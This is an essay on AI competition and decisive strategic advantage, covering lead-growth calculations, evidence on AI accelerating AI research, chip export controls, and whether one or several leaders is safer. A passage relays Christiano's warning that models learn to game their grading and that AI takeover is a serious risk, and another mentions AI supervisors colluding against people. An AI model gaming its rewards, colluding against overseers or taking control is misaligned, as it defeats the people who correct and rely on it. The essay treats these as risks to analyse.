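History gives some reason to expect the field to keep several leaders. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about a simulation of competition in AI, points out that Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded as others imitated them. But a lead in AI may be harder to erode, because AI models can help design their successors and power looms could not. Some of the recent catching up may also have depended on distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, and competitors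 can't do this with a model that its maker keeps for internal use.

A field of evenly matched leaders may be less robust than it looks, because they can fail together. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and Amazon owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose each of three makers has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1%. If half of each maker's risk comes from something they share, such as a chip factory or a flaw in a common training method, the chance is about 5%. Vipra and Korinek warn that customers have the same weakness, because much of the economy may depend on one model or a few.

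The remaining premise is that a short lead can't be used for anything irreversible. It is the hardest to test, because one exception would end the balance.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the exception a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a project's technology and other strengths are enough for "complete world domination". The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes this phrase and observes that people who want the United States to race for such a position usually avoid Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, for example, writes of "robust military superiority".

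Members of an online reading group argued about historical examples under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and carried diseases to which their opponents had no immunity. The group also discussed the American nuclear monopoly of 1945. Critics pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing, so a handful of bombs might not have beaten it.

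They also disagreed about how broad an advantage has to be. By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, who later helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, answered that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. Another member thought this target was too high because a project that could overcome the world's main armies wouldn't need to control most of the economy. Christiano doubted the military route too, because he thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a very rich company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal other people's. But he accepted that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world.

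*Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a more recent military example in its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". In 1991, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. AI companies are usually ahead by only weeks or months, so a short lead would have to grow into a very long one for the comparison to hold.

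### When a three-month lead becomes large

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it grows about sixfold a year. A company that is L years ahead therefore has an efficiency advantage of

6^(s × L),

where s is the speed of progress relative to today's. Three months at today's speed are worth 6^0.25, or about 1.6 times. A rival could make up for that by using 1.6 times as many chips. If progress ran ten times faster, the same three months would be worth 6^2.5, or about 88 times, and hardly any rival could find 88 times as many chips.

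| Speed of progress | 48-day lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Twice as fast | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Ten times as fast | 11 times | 88 times | About 7,800 times |

The bottom row assumes that the rival stays the same number of days behind after progress speeds up. Whether this holds depends on how the acceleration starts. Suppose research becomes ten times faster at any company whose own AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and spends three months at the higher speed while its rival is still working at the old one, so the leader's advantage grows to roughly the 88 times in the table.

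But if the leader sells its new model and the rival uses it for research, so that both companies speed up on the same day, the advantage stays at 1.6 times and the lead shrinks to nine days. Quick public releases therefore help rivals keep up, and a company that kept its best research model to itself would come closer to the larger figure.

The calculation leaves out how many chips each side has, although a leader that also has more chips is further ahead than its algorithms suggest. It also leaves out theft and copying, which narrow a gap. Finally, it assumes the tenfold speed, which may be hard to reach. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, if the computing power available for experiments stayed the same, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 66 to make progress ten times as fast.

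The calculation also doesn't show how an efficiency advantage would become power over anyone. If a company that produces $50 billion worth of goods and services a year somehow raised its output 88-fold, it would produce $4.4 trillion, or about 4% of the world economy. It would be enormous, but far from dominating the world by production alone. Three months of progress at ten times the normal speed equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. To match the 25-year gap in Aschenbrenner's example, progress would have to run at 100 times the normal speed, in weapons as well as software, and the weapons would still need to be built.

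The formula does not cover an advantage in one narrow field, which might need much less. If AI found a way to disable an opponent's communications or nuclear forces, a lead of a few months in cyberattack skills could matter more than any share of world output.

A lead can also grow slowly. The simulation in *Decisive Economic Advantage* models a leading and a following bloc under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and was still growing relative to it. AI sped up its own development in 96% of those cases. The median time to reach that ratio was about 10 years, though a few runs took only three. In another 82 runs, the leader reached it without AI speeding up its own development, nearly always by spending its extra income on more computing power. The percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions used, so they aren't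 probabilities. The simulation leaves out third countries and alliances, and it measures income, not military strength.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The best recent evidence concerns s, the speed of progress, and the companies' own accounts of it differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

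Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term usually suggests AI that improves itself in a loop, but the article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is fairly close to the partial automation described in the October report. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing the same facts in grander terms, or the facts may have changed as Google worked on its later Gemini 4 models. In either case, the interview contains no measurements, while the report was at least written to answer the question.

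METR estimated a much bigger acceleration at Anthropic, a doubling of pace, but the estimate is very uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the main benchmark estimate of 1.9, and reports that METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 or as much as 3. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but they had not thought about it much and METR gave their answers little weight. AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training work on their own.

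METR also warned that Anthropic's progress had been comparatively slow before October 2025, which makes its later pace look faster. Some of the acceleration could therefore be Anthropic catching up. If Anthropic kept progressing twice as fast as Google, the gap between them would widen about sixfold every year, which is hard to reconcile with Google's brief lead in October.

Even with a threefold speed-up, a three-month lead would give less than a fourfold advantage. The present evidence is far from the conditions for an 88-fold advantage, but the trend is a reason for concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving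 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A company could be some way into an acceleration before outsiders could confirm it.

Several companies are trying to build AI that improves itself, which makes it somewhat less likely that one of them will jump ahead alone. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement. Researchers who move between companies take what they know with them. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI, and Google is backing another, Discovery Loop, with money and computing power.

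Christiano has become far more worried than his comments of 2014 suggest. Forbes Australia's *Sock puppets* (2026) reports that in November he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is an expert's judgement about a different danger, in which AI systems take control from everyone, including their makers. But all the leading companies use broadly similar training, so if that training is at fault, having several leaders offers little protection and might only multiply the places where the fault could appear.

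### Chip controls and Moonshot

The United States is meanwhile trying to lengthen its lead over China. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

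Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2026. A developer with that lag at release would be about ten months behind just before its next major release if it released every six months, and about sixteen months behind if it released once a year. At today's rate of progress, the closed models' efficiency advantage at that point would grow from 4.5 times to 11 times.

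The estimate assumes that each new Moonshot model would still arrive only four months behind, which is optimistic if the company has fewer chips for training. But Moonshot may keep some of its access, and it might find Chinese chips or more efficient methods. DeepSeek-R1 came out under earlier controls and was only about a month behind. The new rule is too recent for anyone to have observed its effect.

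If the controls work, several American companies could remain evenly matched while China drops out of the leading group. The companies would still compete for customers, but the balance between states would be gone. That could make the world safer if the leading state is careful and the weaker one accepts its position. It could also make the weaker state more willing to strike, as in the opening example, because waiting would look worse every year.

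Beliefs about a decisive advantage can have this effect even if they are wrong. In a sceptical essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one writer recalls that learning Bostrom's term made Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand. The writer kept meeting people in San Francisco who insisted that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chip production, although Beijing had wanted the island for about seven decades before anyone was talking about AI. If a government interprets everything its rival does as part of a race for domination, it may help to start such a race.

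### Several leaders or one

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to stay clearly ahead, and Amodei has proposed that a coalition of democracies use its lead to win over other countries by sharing the benefits of AI. Bostrom's more abstract version is a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a world government or a set of global rules with effective means of enforcement. A single leader with a secure position can wait for safety work without needing anyone else's agreement. With three makers, three pairs of rivals must trust each other, and with ten makers the number of pairs rises to 45.

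One objection to a single leader is that everyone else would have to trust it. A company or government with no serious rival could use AI to entrench itself, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Also, if one model ran most of the economy, a single undetected fault could appear in hospitals, banks and power stations on the same day.

In a 2007 talk at Stanford, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made an early case for having many powerful AI systems. He imagined a large population of AI agents and people living under a kind of constitution, in which each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. People would be too slow to supervise the AI systems, so other AI systems would do it. This works only if the supervising systems don't share the faults of the ones they supervise, and don't gain more by cooperating against the people.

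Vipra and Korinek see risks in both competition and dominance. Competition may weaken safety work. A dominant maker has more reason to consider the harm it could cause, but it may also gain too much influence over its regulators. They recommend keeping the market open to newcomers and regulating the leading makers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and fair access. Their proposal would reduce the harm from having only a few leaders, but it doesn't settle how many there should be.

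Much of the disagreement is about whether other makers could contain one maker's failure. If each maker independently has a 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system, the annual risk of at least one failure is 2% with one maker, 5.9% with three and 18% with ten. If any such failure would be a catastrophe, fewer makers are safer. But three makers would be as safe as one if the other two makers' systems could detect and stop about two thirds of failures, and safer if they could stop more. The share needed would be higher if competition made each maker less careful, and the systems would stop fewer failures if all three had the same blind spots.
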